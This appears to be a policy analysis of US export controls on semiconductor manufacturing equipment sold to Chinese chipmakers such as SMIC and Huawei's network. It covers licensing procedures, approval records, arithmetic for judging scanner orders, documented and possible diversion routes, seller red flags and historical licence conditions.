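Chips bring far more tools under the rule than any other component does. Almost every modern chipmaking tool contains them, and BIS presumes that any chip, wherever it was made, was made using at least one machine that depends on US technology. The agency therefore treats a single chip inside a foreign tool as a red flag that the rule covers the tool. CSIS says this could conceivably cover every chipmaking tool in the world, including one built in China with Chinese chips. Nobody in Washington expects Chinese toolmakers to comply, CSIS adds, and the rule mainly constrains American and allied companies that would face real legal and financial risk if they broke it.

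### The exemption for allied countries

Such a broad claim would have caused serious trouble with allies, and BIS exempted most of them. The December 2024 rule lists 33 countries, including Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. Exports of chipmaking tools from these countries are generally exempt from the two new versions. For the advanced-only tools, a country not on the list can also be exempt if it has equivalent controls, meaning it puts the tool on its own control list and judges applications by the same policy. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33, and CSIS reports that officials hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to adopt equivalent controls.

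The exemption depends on both the seller's nationality and where the tool ships from. The table shows the original December 2024 terms for a sale to a Footnote 5 buyer such as SMIC Beijing. BIS uses the number 3B993 for a class of sensitive node-agnostic tools that includes some immersion scanners.

| Shipment to a Footnote 5 buyer | Foreign-made tools that need a US licence under the rule |
|---|---|
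| From the Netherlands or Japan, by a company without a Chinese parent | None |
| From the Netherlands or Japan, by a company with a Chinese parent | Class 3B993 |
| From South Korea, by a South Korean company | Class 3B993, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| From Malaysia, by a Dutch or Japanese company | Class 3B993 |
| From Malaysia, by a US or South Korean company | The whole list |

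A Dutch company that ships a scanner from the Netherlands is subject to Dutch export rules, but if it ships the same scanner from a Malaysian warehouse it also needs an American licence. CSIS thinks this gives toolmakers less reason to move production out of allied countries, as ASML threatened to do in early 2024. It also removes an advantage that American toolmakers had gained by expanding their factories in Asia, since a machine assembled in Malaysia is now clearly subject to US rules if it is going to a Footnote 5 buyer.

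Because of the exemption, no single authority sees the whole order in a plant-by-plant review. BIS may be assessing a plant's etchers while the Dutch government decides on its scanners.

### Who decides

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS. The application identifies the parties, classifies the tool and gives its quantity, value and intended use. Much of this information comes from the buyer, and the seller is supposed to check it before passing it on. Two of the red flags that BIS added in December 2024 bear directly on the application. One arises when a plant that supposedly makes mature chips orders equipment designed for advanced ones. The other arises when the final owner is uncertain, for example when a distributor with no factory orders a machine that the supplier would normally customise and install for the user.

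BIS shares applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, under a procedure that President Clinton set out in Executive Order 12981 in 1995. BIS has nine days to deal with an application itself or refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. Its chair, a Commerce Department appointee, hears the others and then decides, within 14 days. A department that dislikes the result has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which votes by majority within 11 days. It can appeal again, on the same timetable, to a board of cabinet members, and finally has five days to take the case to the President. Added up, the steps come to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or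 sending it to the President:

9 + 30 + 14 + 5 + 11 + 5 + 11 + 5 = 90.

The time BIS spends waiting for more information from the applicant, or for officials to check the buyer abroad, does not count toward the review deadline, so a difficult case can take much longer.

This procedure favours the Commerce Department in close cases. An objection from the Pentagon does not by itself block a licence, whereas a single vote can block the removal of a company from the Entity List. To stop a sale that the committee's chair favours, the Pentagon has to appeal, which uses up political capital, and it is unlikely to do that for every etcher. The reviewers also have little time for any one plant. According to CSIS, BIS has a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

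### The approval record for SMIC's suppliers

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released BIS figures on licences for suppliers of two Chinese companies, SMIC and Huawei, from 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021), BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, about 90 per cent of the applications, for more than $41 billion of goods. It approved 113, or about 70 per cent, for suppliers of Huawei, which faced a presumption of denial on most items.

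The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) says that BIS denied fewer than 1 per cent of the SMIC applications. This is compatible with the 90 per cent approval rate. If 188 approvals were 90 per cent of the total, there were about 209 applications, of which BIS denied at most two. About 19 were then neither approved nor denied, most likely because BIS returned them without a decision or had not yet made one. The letter blames the low denial rate on the 2020 listing, which reserved strict treatment for tools "uniquely" needed at 10 nm and below, and recalls an earlier warning that this would lead to few or no restrictions on SMIC.

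The $41 billion is better read as a ceiling on several years of trade, covering spare parts and materials as well as machines. It cannot be what SMIC bought in five months, because it is more than four times SMIC's revenue for all of 2025 and comes to about $218 million a licence. In a statement that VnExpress carried in 2022, BIS said that licences are generally valid for four years and that suppliers leave a substantial number partly unused.

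The period also covers two policies. SMIC joined the Entity List on 18 December 2020, so for almost the first six weeks the only special restriction on its suppliers came from the September letters, which were based on the stricter military-use rules. BIS complained that the figures could "mislead industry" because they were "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021), a law firm's note.

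A second release covers the first three months of 2022. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* reports that BIS denied 8 per cent of applications to supply companies in China on the Entity List. VnExpress reported 192 approvals. These figures do not separate SMIC from the other companies.

In its defence, BIS told reporters that four departments had carefully reviewed the applications, and that for some well-known Chinese companies it was applying policies from the first Trump administration that carried no presumption of denial. It also said that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, another law firm's note, makes a similar point about the first release. This is a fair objection to treating the approval rate as a measure of laxity,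 because a strict agency and a lenient one could both approve 90 per cent of applications if sellers drop their doubtful orders before applying. Both releases also predate the plant-level controls of October 2022 and the stricter SMIC terms of December 2024.

### Fuller's criticism and the industry's case

Fuller, who studies China's technology industry at Copenhagen Business School, considered the licensing in the year after October 2022 "surprisingly loose". A source close to American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. According to Fuller, SMIC could not get licences for advanced equipment at its Shanghai plant, so it ordered machines for its older plants, including some that only the Shanghai plant could plausibly use. Fuller thinks BIS should have refused licences for those machines for that reason alone.

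Trade figures give this some support. Sales to China by Applied Materials and Lam Research were down for nearly three quarters after the new controls, then Chinese companies bought heavily from both in the third quarter of 2023. Chinese buyers were also rushing to stock up before Dutch and Japanese controls took effect, but that does not obviously explain a surge in purchases of American tools. BIS was much stricter with Yangtze Memory, a Chinese flash memory maker that it put on the Entity List in December 2022, so it could evidently refuse licences when it wanted to.

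Fuller goes further and calls SMIC's 7 nm chip for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023, a direct result of loose licensing. That is too strong if it refers to licensing in the year after the October 2022 controls, because CSIS dates SMIC's first 7 nm sales to July 2022 at the latest. Licences from that year may have helped SMIC make more of the chips, but it could already make them. The evidence about how BIS treated the technical standards also rests on an anonymous interview.

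The toolmakers' case, as Fuller reports it, is that the rules are too broad. Many public comments in 2022 argued that the technical standards were so wide that BIS would have to refuse equipment for mature plants, which the policy was not meant to touch. Lam and other foreign suppliers also worried, with some grounds, about losing mature-node customers to Chinese rivals. GTA, a Chinese foundry with mature processes, bought only 13.2 per cent of its etching tools from Lam and Tokyo Electron in the first ten months of 2022, and foreign suppliers' share there had fallen by 45 percentage points in a year. Chinese companies' share of deposition tool sales to domestic foundries rose from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent over the same ten months. Fuller correctly replies that these gains were mostly in mature processes and less critical steps, but the toolmakers wanted to keep selling to mature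 plants.

BIS responded to the complaints in October 2023 by narrowing the standards. According to Fuller, it changed the wording for some tools from equipment "capable of" advanced production to equipment "designed for" it. A reviewer who applies the narrower wording will let through a machine designed for 28 nm, even if engineers can use it for 7 nm. The reviewer then mainly has to check whether the plant really needs the machine for 28 nm.

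### Does the order fit the plant?

For lithography, a reviewer can check this with arithmetic. A finer process needs more exposures on each wafer, so a mature plant needs far fewer immersion scanners than a 7 nm plant with the same output. The number required is

scanners needed = (wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer) ÷ (wafers per hour × hours per month × share of time in use).

"Exposures" here means passes through an immersion scanner. A mature process prints many of its layers on older, cheaper dry machines, and those passes do not count.

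Consider a hypothetical plant that makes 40,000 wafers a month on a mature process with 10 immersion exposures per wafer. Its scanners print 275 wafers an hour and are in use for 60 per cent of a 720-hour month. Each scanner can then make

275 × 720 × 0.6 = 118,800 exposures a month.

The plant needs 40,000 × 10 = 400,000 exposures, which is 3.4 scanners' worth, so it has to buy four. A 7 nm process, with 35 immersion exposures per wafer, would need 1.4 million exposures, or 11.8 scanners' worth, so the plant would have to buy twelve.

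Suppose the mature plant orders ten scanners but needs only four for its declared work. The other six could make 6 × 118,800 = 712,800 exposures a month, enough for about 20,000 wafers at 7 nm. CSIS estimated SMIC's whole 7 nm output in late 2024 at the low tens of thousands of wafers a month, so the spare scanners at this one plant could support production on a similar scale, given enough etching and deposition tools.

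Published figures exist for most of these inputs, but they differ. *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016), a paper by ASML engineers, gives 275 wafers an hour for the NXT:1980Di. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives 275 to 330 for the 1980 series and a ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, which assumes that the machine prints every hour of the year.

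Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, assumed only 165 an hour, on the grounds that SMIC would use twice the light dose behind ASML's claim of 330. They counted just over 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. To be cautious they assumed that 60 layers needed the latest scanners, and concluded that 15 scanners could support 30,000 wafers a month. The formula reproduces their result only if the scanners never stop:

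15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 29,700.

At 80 per cent use, the same scanners would support about 24,000.

The share of time in use is the least certain input. Graphien reports that ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97 per cent of the time, but an available scanner may still be waiting for wafers. SemiAnalysis puts the long-run utilisation of whole plants at about 80 per cent. The 10 exposures for the mature process are an assumption. The table shows how the answer changes under three sets of inputs, with the mature process held at 10 exposures and output at 40,000 wafers a month.

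| | Worked example | Slow scanners | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 165 | 330 |
| Share of time in use | 60% | 80% | 97% |
| Immersion exposures per 7 nm wafer | 35 | 40 | 35 |
| Scanners needed, mature plant | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Scanners needed, 7 nm plant | 12 | 17 | 7 |
| Spare scanners in an order for ten | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 nm wafers a month from the spare scanners | about 20,000 | about 12,000 | about 53,000 |

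In all three cases the mature plant has at least twice as many scanners as it needs, so an order for ten deserves questions whichever inputs the reviewer prefers. An order for six would be much harder to judge, because the plant needs five if the scanners are slow and two at the upper limit.

### What defeats the calculation

A growing company has a good reason to order more scanners than it needs today. A mature plant making 118,800 wafers a month would need exactly ten scanners, so a buyer that plans to triple its output can justify the whole order. SMIC's lines are nearly full and it is building new plants, which makes such a plan believable. A reviewer can ask whether the building has room for the extra wafers and whether the buyer has ordered the other tools in proportion, but the expansion may be years away, and until then the scanners are available for other work.

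Even a plant with no plans to grow needs spare capacity to cover breakdowns, surges in demand and rework, in which engineers strip off the resist and reprint a layer that landed out of position. Graphien notes that a plant with a rework rate of 30 per cent would need 30 per cent more scanners, which would raise the hypothetical mature plant's requirement from 3.4 to 4.4, or five machines. Engineers can also help an older scanner reach 7 nm by slowing it down, taking more alignment measurements and reworking more wafers, all of which use up scanner time. A buyer that says it needs extra machines for quality control may therefore be telling the truth whether it plans to make mature chips or 7 nm chips.

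The arithmetic is also of little use for most other machines. Patel and colleagues argue that most of the deposition, etching, cleaning, inspection and implant tools for 7 nm, and even 5 nm, can plausibly serve 28 nm as well. They allege that SMIC bought such tools "for 28nm" and used them for 7 nm. A reviewer could write the same formula for etchers, since finer processes need more etching steps. But a plant uses many kinds of etcher, and public estimates of steps per wafer for each kind are scarce. This matters especially for BIS because American companies mostly sell etchers and deposition tools. The formula works best for scanners, which ASML usually ships from the Netherlands under Dutch export controls.

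Reviewers also need to know more than the model when the tool is a scanner. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, testified to a House subcommittee that the Netherlands allows sales of the NXT:1980i to certain Chinese companies for mature production, and that the buyers then stockpile the machines or divert them to more advanced lines. The count therefore has to include scanners the plant already owns. If the hypothetical plant had four before it ordered ten, all ten would be spare.

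Most of the figures a reviewer needs come from the buyer. The American Enterprise Institute criticises the present controls for relying on the buyer's declared use, and proposes limits based on a scanner's measurable capabilities, such as overlay and lens aperture. BIS would then not have to judge the buyer's intentions, but the limits would also restrict some machines that would in fact make mature chips.

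In the hypothetical case, the buyer could make an order for ten scanners look reasonable without lying outrageously. If it reported 55,000 wafers a month instead of 40,000, and 20 immersion exposures per wafer instead of 10, the formula would give 9.3 scanners. SMIC publishes neither figure for its individual plants.

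## How a permitted sale can end up serving a restricted plant

A buyer with a reasonable-looking order can get a tool for a permitted plant, and that tool can still help make advanced chips. The owner may move it, or install it somewhere other than the address on the paperwork. The owner may also leave it in place and bring wafers to it, or a connected company may buy the tool instead. Moving parts, software or engineers to another building can also provide some of the tool's benefits there.

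The evidence is stronger for some of these routes than for others. A route counts as *documented* if a government has publicly found that someone used it, *probable* if circumstantial evidence suggests someone used it, and *possible* if it would work but nobody has published evidence of its use.

Under US law, a change in how a tool is used within one country counts as an in-country transfer. A company can therefore breach the terms of a tool's export without moving it, if it starts using the tool to process wafers from a restricted plant.

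### Moving the machine after installation

Chipmakers move tools when they retire a process and rearrange their lines, and there is a large market for used machines. To move a machine, workers first shut it down and purge its gases and chemicals. Riggers then disconnect it from power, exhaust and vacuum lines, many of which run through the floor to pumps on the level below, wrap it against dust and carry it out. The new site needs the same connections in the right places. After reassembly, engineers calibrate the machine, run test wafers and qualify it again for every recipe it will run, because a small error in the depth of one etch can ruin a chip.

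Scanners are also difficult to add to an existing line because each lens distorts the pattern slightly in its own way. A layer printed on one machine therefore never aligns perfectly with a layer printed on another. The US thresholds of 1.5 and 2.4 nm apply to the alignment error of a single machine, and the error between two machines is larger. Engineers who add a scanner to a 7 nm line have to measure its distortions and correct them to match the scanners already there, or use the new one for all the layers that must align closely with one another.

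How hard a machine is to move depends mostly on its connections and on how sensitive the process is to small changes. A rough ranking looks like this:

| Tool | Effort to move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and measurement tools | Low | Few gas or chemical lines, and they leave the wafer unchanged |
| Cleaning tools | Low to moderate | Chemical supply and drains |
| Etching and deposition tools | Moderate | Hazardous gases and pumps, and recipes to requalify in each chamber |
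| Ion implanters | Moderate to high | Size, weight, high voltage and toxic source gases |
| Immersion scanners | High | A floor free of vibration, a link to the coating and developing machine, and matching to other scanners |

American companies mostly sell etching and deposition tools. These are awkward to move, but a company that runs chip plants is well able to do it.

Downtime is a weaker deterrent for a buyer that ordered more scanners than it needs. The hypothetical mature plant described earlier owns ten scanners and needs four, so it could move one of its six spares without losing output, however long the job takes. At 35 exposures per wafer, that scanner's 118,800 exposures a month would be enough for about 3,400 wafers a month at 7 nm. If the plant owned only four scanners and gave one up, every month from then on it would fall 43,600 exposures short of its needs and lose about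 4,360 mature wafers.

It is harder to assess whether dependence on the supplier would stop a plant from moving a tool. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024, SemiAnalysis) calls it "trivial" to change what a tool does after delivery, but describes no actual move. It also predicts that existing Chinese plants would be severely handicapped within six months, and perhaps unable to run, if Washington blocked sales and servicing of all equipment with any American content. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a plant that depends so heavily on its suppliers would struggle to relocate and requalify a scanner without them. However, US rules have kept Americans from supporting China's advanced plants since October 2022, and SMIC still shipped its improved 7 nm process in 2023, so its own staff, or engineers from other countries, can evidently do a good deal without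 American support.

In November 2024 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the progress at SMSC, SMIC's most advanced plant, "a smoking gun" for a violation of US law. He reasoned that the plant would lack the American tools and parts it needs if buyers were keeping strictly to their licences. He also noted that Chinese law lets the government compel a company to hand over any item, regardless of the terms of a US licence.

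The 7 nm chips do not prove that SMSC took machines from a mature plant. SMIC bought many American tools legally before September 2020 and still uses them. Patel and colleagues themselves describe another lawful source. Until the rules changed in December 2024, the US toolmaker Lam Research could sell an advanced etching chamber made in Malaysia to a listed Chinese logic plant, provided no Americans took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. SMSC could have got some of its equipment through such sales.

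Moving an installed tool is possible, and for most types not especially hard, but no government appears to have published a case of a named machine leaving a permitted plant for a restricted one. The Foundation for American Innovation has testified that Chinese buyers divert older immersion scanners, which are the hardest machines to move, but a think tank's assertion carries less weight than an official finding.

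### A delivery address that is not the destination

A tool still in its crate is much easier to redirect than an installed one. It doesn't have to be decommissioned, no mature line loses output, and engineers install and qualify it only once, wherever it goes. Patel and colleagues say buyers can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any plant, restricted or not.

Chipmakers have ordinary reasons to store tools. Buildings finish late, and Chinese buyers have repeatedly stocked up before new controls took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed for this in December 2024, explaining that moving a tool from a warehouse to a plant is not an in-country transfer if that plant was the intended user at the time of export. Whether the move counts as a transfer thus depends on what the buyer intended months earlier. Watching the truck leave the warehouse would not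 reveal that intention, and customs records probably would not either.

The toolmaker's installation engineers are best placed to notice that a tool has been redirected to a restricted plant, because they have to go where the machine is. A buyer planning to redirect one must keep them away, mislead them about the building, or find someone else to do the work.

There is little public evidence that owners use their own warehouses in this way, so that version of the route is only a possibility, but buying through an intermediary is documented. In September 2025 BIS put two Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai), on the Entity List. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 32 to Entity List for Diverting Items to China, Russia* (2025), BIS said that they had illegally acquired US-origin chipmaking equipment for listed parties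 including SMIC and its Beijing affiliate SMNC. Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025) also says they supplied SMNC. Neither buyer had been on the list before, so a seller that checked only names would have found no problem. Listing them closes that channel but does not affect the machines already delivered.

This finding goes further than those in the December 2024 rule, which people often cite as proof of diversion at SMIC. In that rule, BIS said only that SMIC's research arm and the Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing "have acquired or attempted to acquire" US tools or components that risked supporting advanced production at listed plants. BIS did not specify which of the two had bought anything, whether the goods were machines or parts, or whether any of them reached another plant. A research centre can also support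 production elsewhere by developing a process on its own tools and sending only the recipe.

The rule contains a weaker finding about AccoTest of Hong Kong and three related companies, whose Chinese names identify them as suppliers of chip-testing equipment. BIS listed them because they presented "a risk of diversion" of US goods to listed parties. BIS presumably had evidence for both findings, since it needs specific facts to list a company, but neither finding is that a tool was transferred.

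### Wafers that cross a bridge

The best-known example of diversion in China's chip industry involves moving wafers between plants while the tools stay in place. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that a wafer bridge joins two of SMIC's plants. They argue that the buildings are effectively one plant, because the bridge's automated overhead track can carry wafers between the cleanrooms without leaving clean air. One building makes advanced logic for AI chips, while the other is supposed to run only older processes and can therefore import tools that the first cannot.

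SemiAnalysis included its own picture of the bridge between the buildings. A picture can show that a bridge exists, but not what travels through it, in which direction, or which machines process the wafers on arrival. For that part of its case, SemiAnalysis relies on a rhetorical question, asking whether readers believe the buildings share nothing over the bridge.

Members of Congress repeated the story within weeks but described the legal position a little differently from SemiAnalysis, which had called the second building "free" to import. In his letter, McCaul identified the restricted building as SMSC's and complained that BIS might refuse a tool there but license the same tool for the building at the other end of the bridge. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), wrote that one building faced "a harsh BIS licensing policy" and the other "more lax restrictions".

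If the second building belonged to one of the listed SMIC companies, every American sale to it needed a licence, which BIS judged case by case. If it belonged to an unlisted subsidiary, a seller with good grounds to think it was a mature-node plant could ship most tools without a licence. None of the three accounts names the owner. The two letters fit ownership by a listed company better, in which case BIS could have refused each American tool that went in after the 2020 listing. Both letters cite the SemiAnalysis article as their source for the bridge, so the three accounts amount to one piece of evidence that it exists.

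The bridge makes it easy to send SMSC's wafers to the neighbouring plant's tools and bring them back. The politicians had a different mechanism in mind. Moolenaar warned that SMIC could use such a tunnel "to transfer sensitive U.S. technology between facilities", and McCaul worried about items reaching SMSC. But a wafer track carries sealed boxes of wafers, and an etching machine would not fit on it.

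The amount of traffic this would take is modest. Suppose the advanced building sends 10,000 wafers a month next door for ten steps each, every step needs a crossing in both directions, and a standard box holds 25 wafers. That makes

10,000 × 10 × 2 ÷ 25 = 8,000 crossings a month,

or about 11 an hour, which is light work for an automated track. A company could drive the same boxes between unconnected buildings, but every trip would add handling and delay, and some steps have to follow one another within hours, before a fresh surface oxidises. The matching problem applies to scanners here too. Engineers would either correct for the differences between the buildings' machines or send the closely aligned layers across as a group.

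SMIC could have innocent reasons for building the bridge between the two plants. They could share testing and measurement equipment, or the advanced plant could help make older chips when it has spare capacity. SMIC's lines were running at about 97 per cent of capacity in late 2026, so the mature plant has little spare capacity to help the advanced one. But SMIC earns little from a 28 nm wafer compared with the value that Beijing and Huawei place on a 7 nm one, and US rules made tools scarce only in the advanced plant. For these reasons, the plants probably share the processing of advanced wafers, although the public evidence consists only of motive and opportunity.

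Five weeks after the article appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security acted on the risk by adding the red flag that treats connected buildings as one facility unless an advisory opinion clears the less advanced one. It did not name SMIC. Most SMIC companies on the Entity List now face a presumption of denial, so the red flag matters most if an unlisted subsidiary owns the building.

Two days after BIS issued the rule, Moolenaar told the Commerce Department that it had "created a new loophole" for plants joined by bridges or tunnels. The text seems to contradict him, since it tightened the treatment of connected buildings. Moolenaar may have had the advisory opinion in mind. To resolve the red flag, BIS has to confirm that the building's own production node is not advanced, and a building that sells only 28 nm chips could seem to pass even if it etches wafers for the building next door.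 The safeguard therefore depends on whether BIS would count a few steps done for another building as advanced production. The new flag also doesn't address tools that entered the second building before December 2024.

### The company across the street

A permitted sale can serve a restricted plant even without a bridge between buildings, if a friendly company sets up next door. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei has used this approach on a large scale, building a network of plants through acquisitions and start-ups, many of which were not on the Entity List although Huawei was. In their main example, PXW Semiconductor Manufactory, which is on the list and which they describe as an advanced logic producer, has a plant in Shenzhen. Across the street, Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up not on the list, was building a cleanroom. Pengjin's declared business is chips made of gallium nitride, a material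 that suits power and radio electronics.

The article supports this with satellite imagery credited to SkyWatch and says such sites took very little time to find. Imagery can show that two sites face each other and that one is under construction. The claim that Huawei controls both comes from the article's own chart of corporate ties, which it calls incomplete, and the claim that they share tools is inferred from the imagery and the chart together. The article argues that Pengjin could import nearly every Western tool needed for 7 nm, except EUV scanners and a few other machines under country-wide control.

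The wafer size of the tools Pengjin orders would be a fairly good sign of whether they are meant for gallium nitride production or for PXW. Manufacturers have mostly made gallium nitride chips on wafers of 200 mm or less, and advanced logic needs 300 mm. A series of orders from Pengjin for 300 mm etchers would therefore be hard to explain. Machines for 200 mm wafers would be of little use to PXW. Sellers and licensing officers can see these specifications, though the public cannot.

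The paper's second example is weaker. It is a new plant beside a SMIC site, owned by Shenzhen Pensun, a company not on the Entity List. The paper calls SMIC the leader in advanced logic in China. That is true of the group, but the neighbouring site appears from its location to be SMIC Shenzhen, which has no Footnote 5 finding and no public record of advanced production. Diverting a tool from Pensun to a mature-node SMIC plant would break the Entity List rules but add little to 7 nm output.

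The evidence that Huawei uses unlisted companies to buy equipment is stronger than the evidence about any one pair of neighbours. In October 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the Commerce Department to act against plants that they said Huawei was using to get around US law (*Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network*, 2024). Taipei Times (2024) reported that the letter relied on Bloomberg's reporting and named three likely members of the network: Pengxinxu (a different company from PXW), SwaySure and Si'En Qingdao. Less than seven weeks later, BIS listed all three, finding a significant risk that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips in China. It also gave PXW a Footnote 5 mark, but it did not add Pengjin or Pensun to the list.

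SemiAnalysis estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27 per cent from 2023 and from effectively nothing in 2022. If that is right, Huawei's associates were the world's fourth-largest buyer. But the figure covers purchases, not later transfers, and most of the machines may well have stayed with the companies that ordered them. An unlisted company that buys tools for its own advanced line evades the list without diverting anything to a neighbour.

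Unlisted companies are therefore probably buying on Huawei's behalf, and BIS thought the risk serious enough to act on. It is possible, but less likely, that tools or wafers move between Pengjin and PXW. The suspended affiliates rule might not help even if it returns in January, because it depends on ownership and would not cover a company that Huawei controls by other means. National Law Review advises extra diligence in such cases.

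### Parts, software and experienced people

Whole machines are the easiest part of a chip plant's capability to count, but parts can be nearly as useful to a restricted line that already has machines. A vacuum pump or power supply from an etcher in a mature plant can keep the same model running in a restricted plant next door. Ordinary maintenance uses up parts all the time, so an owner can order a few extra without attracting attention, and parts need far less requalification than a whole machine. BIS's finding about SMIC's research arm covered "tools or components", so it may rest partly on parts. That possibility and the ease of the method make diversion of parts probable.

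Upgrades raise a similar problem for scanners. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling equipment that improves the productivity of certain deep-ultraviolet scanners, along with related software and technology. One of the new entries covers technology that raises a scanner's output by more than 1 per cent, averaged over any period. An upgrade from 275 wafers an hour to 278 would therefore be covered. The threshold is so low because many older scanners are already in China, and a series of small improvements could substitute for new machines.

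Access to software can also expire, which gives the seller some continuing control over it. Under the same rule, a software key, the code that lets a user run a program or machine, needs the same authorisation as the thing it unlocks. If BIS lists a buyer after the original sale, the next renewal of the key needs a licence, even if the buyer has used the software for years. BIS aimed the clarification mainly at chip-design software and did not change its existing policies on keys that unlock dormant features of a machine.

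People are the hardest to control, because an engineer who learned to run an etcher at a mature plant can do the same job at a restricted one, and US rules cannot stop a Chinese citizen from changing employers in Shanghai. Knowledge can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Patel and colleagues describe Chinese plants that install a domestic tool beside a Western one and run the same experiments on both, so that the domestic toolmaker can use the Western machine's data and calibration. The improved Chinese tool can then go to any plant, including a restricted one, without the Western tool being moved.

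Hua Hong's Fab 6, where SiCarrier reportedly helped with the 7 nm research, shows a related pattern. If the anonymous sources in the report that Newsmax carried are right, outside expertise came to a plant that already had its machines, and the plant's purpose changed while the machines stayed. This probably happened at Fab 6. Staff movement between plants is so common that it must happen more widely, but there is little public evidence on whether it has carried controlled technology into SMSC.

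### The warning signs that BIS gives sellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on sellers to notice most of this. Under *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, a seller can generally take the customer's word about who will use a product and for what, provided nothing looks abnormal. Once a warning sign appears, the seller must ask questions. If the answers do not explain it, the seller must either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks liability for knowing about the violation.

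The guidance warns companies against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to discuss a product's real use with customers. It also says that what one employee knows may count as known to the company. McCaul said in the 2024 letter that toolmakers might be self-blinding in their dealings with SMIC.

BIS added eight signs to the list in December 2024, and several were evidently written with chip plants in mind. They match some of the routes better than others.

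| Route | What the seller should notice | What the sign can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or altered tool | A request to install, service or upgrade a machine whose licence history is unclear, or one that a third party has altered for more advanced work | An owner who never asks the supplier for help |
| Delivery elsewhere | A distributor with no factory, a freight forwarder as final destination, or a buyer who declines routine installation | A real chipmaker's own warehouse |
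| Wafers that travel | A bridge, tunnel or other connection to a building that makes advanced chips | Boxes that go by road |
| Unlisted sister company | A new customer whose managers or lead engineers also work for a listed company, or who wants an item designed for a customer since listed | A new company with unfamiliar staff and standard orders |
| Plant that changes its purpose | Orders for tools that only advanced plants need, or old marketing that advertised advanced chips | Ordinary tools that serve both kinds of plant |

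The sign about old marketing covers what a customer advertised before 7 October 2022, when the first broad controls came in. It is useful when the company has since deleted those claims from its website.

The warning signs about service requests may be the most practical of the new ones. A seller that missed the original diversion has another chance to catch it when the owner asks for a repair or an upgrade, and it can refuse the work if the owner cannot account for the machine's licence. How well this works depends on how much the owner needs the seller, which is uncertain here, as it is when a scanner is moved.

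The warning signs on the list do not include being near an advanced plant. A seller to Pengjin, which is across the street from one, would therefore have to notice shared managers or a suspicious order. Patel and colleagues want BIS to check the geography of new plants and update the Entity List every month. Restricting plants by location alone would affect many innocent companies, since Chinese cities group chip plants in industrial parks, but a seller could reasonably look harder at an order if the buyer's neighbour is on the Entity List.

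## Attaching conditions to the sale

BIS can approve a doubtful order with conditions instead of refusing it. It may specify the building where the tool must be kept, bar the buyer from moving or reselling it without permission, limit what the buyer makes with it, and require reports or access for inspectors. Most of these duties fall on the seller, because it holds the licence and is subject to American courts. The buyer may have to give a written promise, but if it breaks that promise, BIS can do little beyond refusing it further goods.

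Licence terms are normally confidential, but one full set is public because the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas waived its confidentiality for *Export Controls* (1996), an investigation by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

### The conditions of 1994

McDonnell Douglas sold CATIC surplus machine tools from a plant it was closing in Columbus, Ohio, which had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. CATIC, the main purchasing arm of China's military and of many Chinese civil aviation companies, was to install the tools at a new machining centre in Beijing and make parts for the Trunkliner, a McDonnell Douglas airliner that the two sides were building together in China. The Commerce Department approved the exports on 14 September 1994 with 14 conditions, some copied from earlier licences. The table lists the main conditions.

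| Condition | Who had to act | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the machines at the CATIC centre, and store them in one place until it is ready | CATIC, with McDonnell Douglas certifying delivery and installation | A machine in the wrong place | Forbidden work at the right address |
| No resale or transfer without US approval | CATIC | Nothing by itself | Any move that nobody reports |
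| Run only approved part programs, behind a password | The plant's operators | Tampering with the password, if someone checks | Work by authorised staff who break the rules |
| Fit a meter that records running hours, and log it daily | The plant's operators, with quarterly copies to the government | Unexpectedly long hours | What the machine made |
| Quarterly reports for two years after installation, with a right of access at any time | McDonnell Douglas | Parts that do not belong to the Trunkliner | Whether those parts are military or civilian |
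| Report any change in the aircraft contract | McDonnell Douglas | Spare machining capacity | A change the company plays down |
| A visit by a US official after installation | The US government, by arrangement with China | Where the machines are | Everything, if China refuses |

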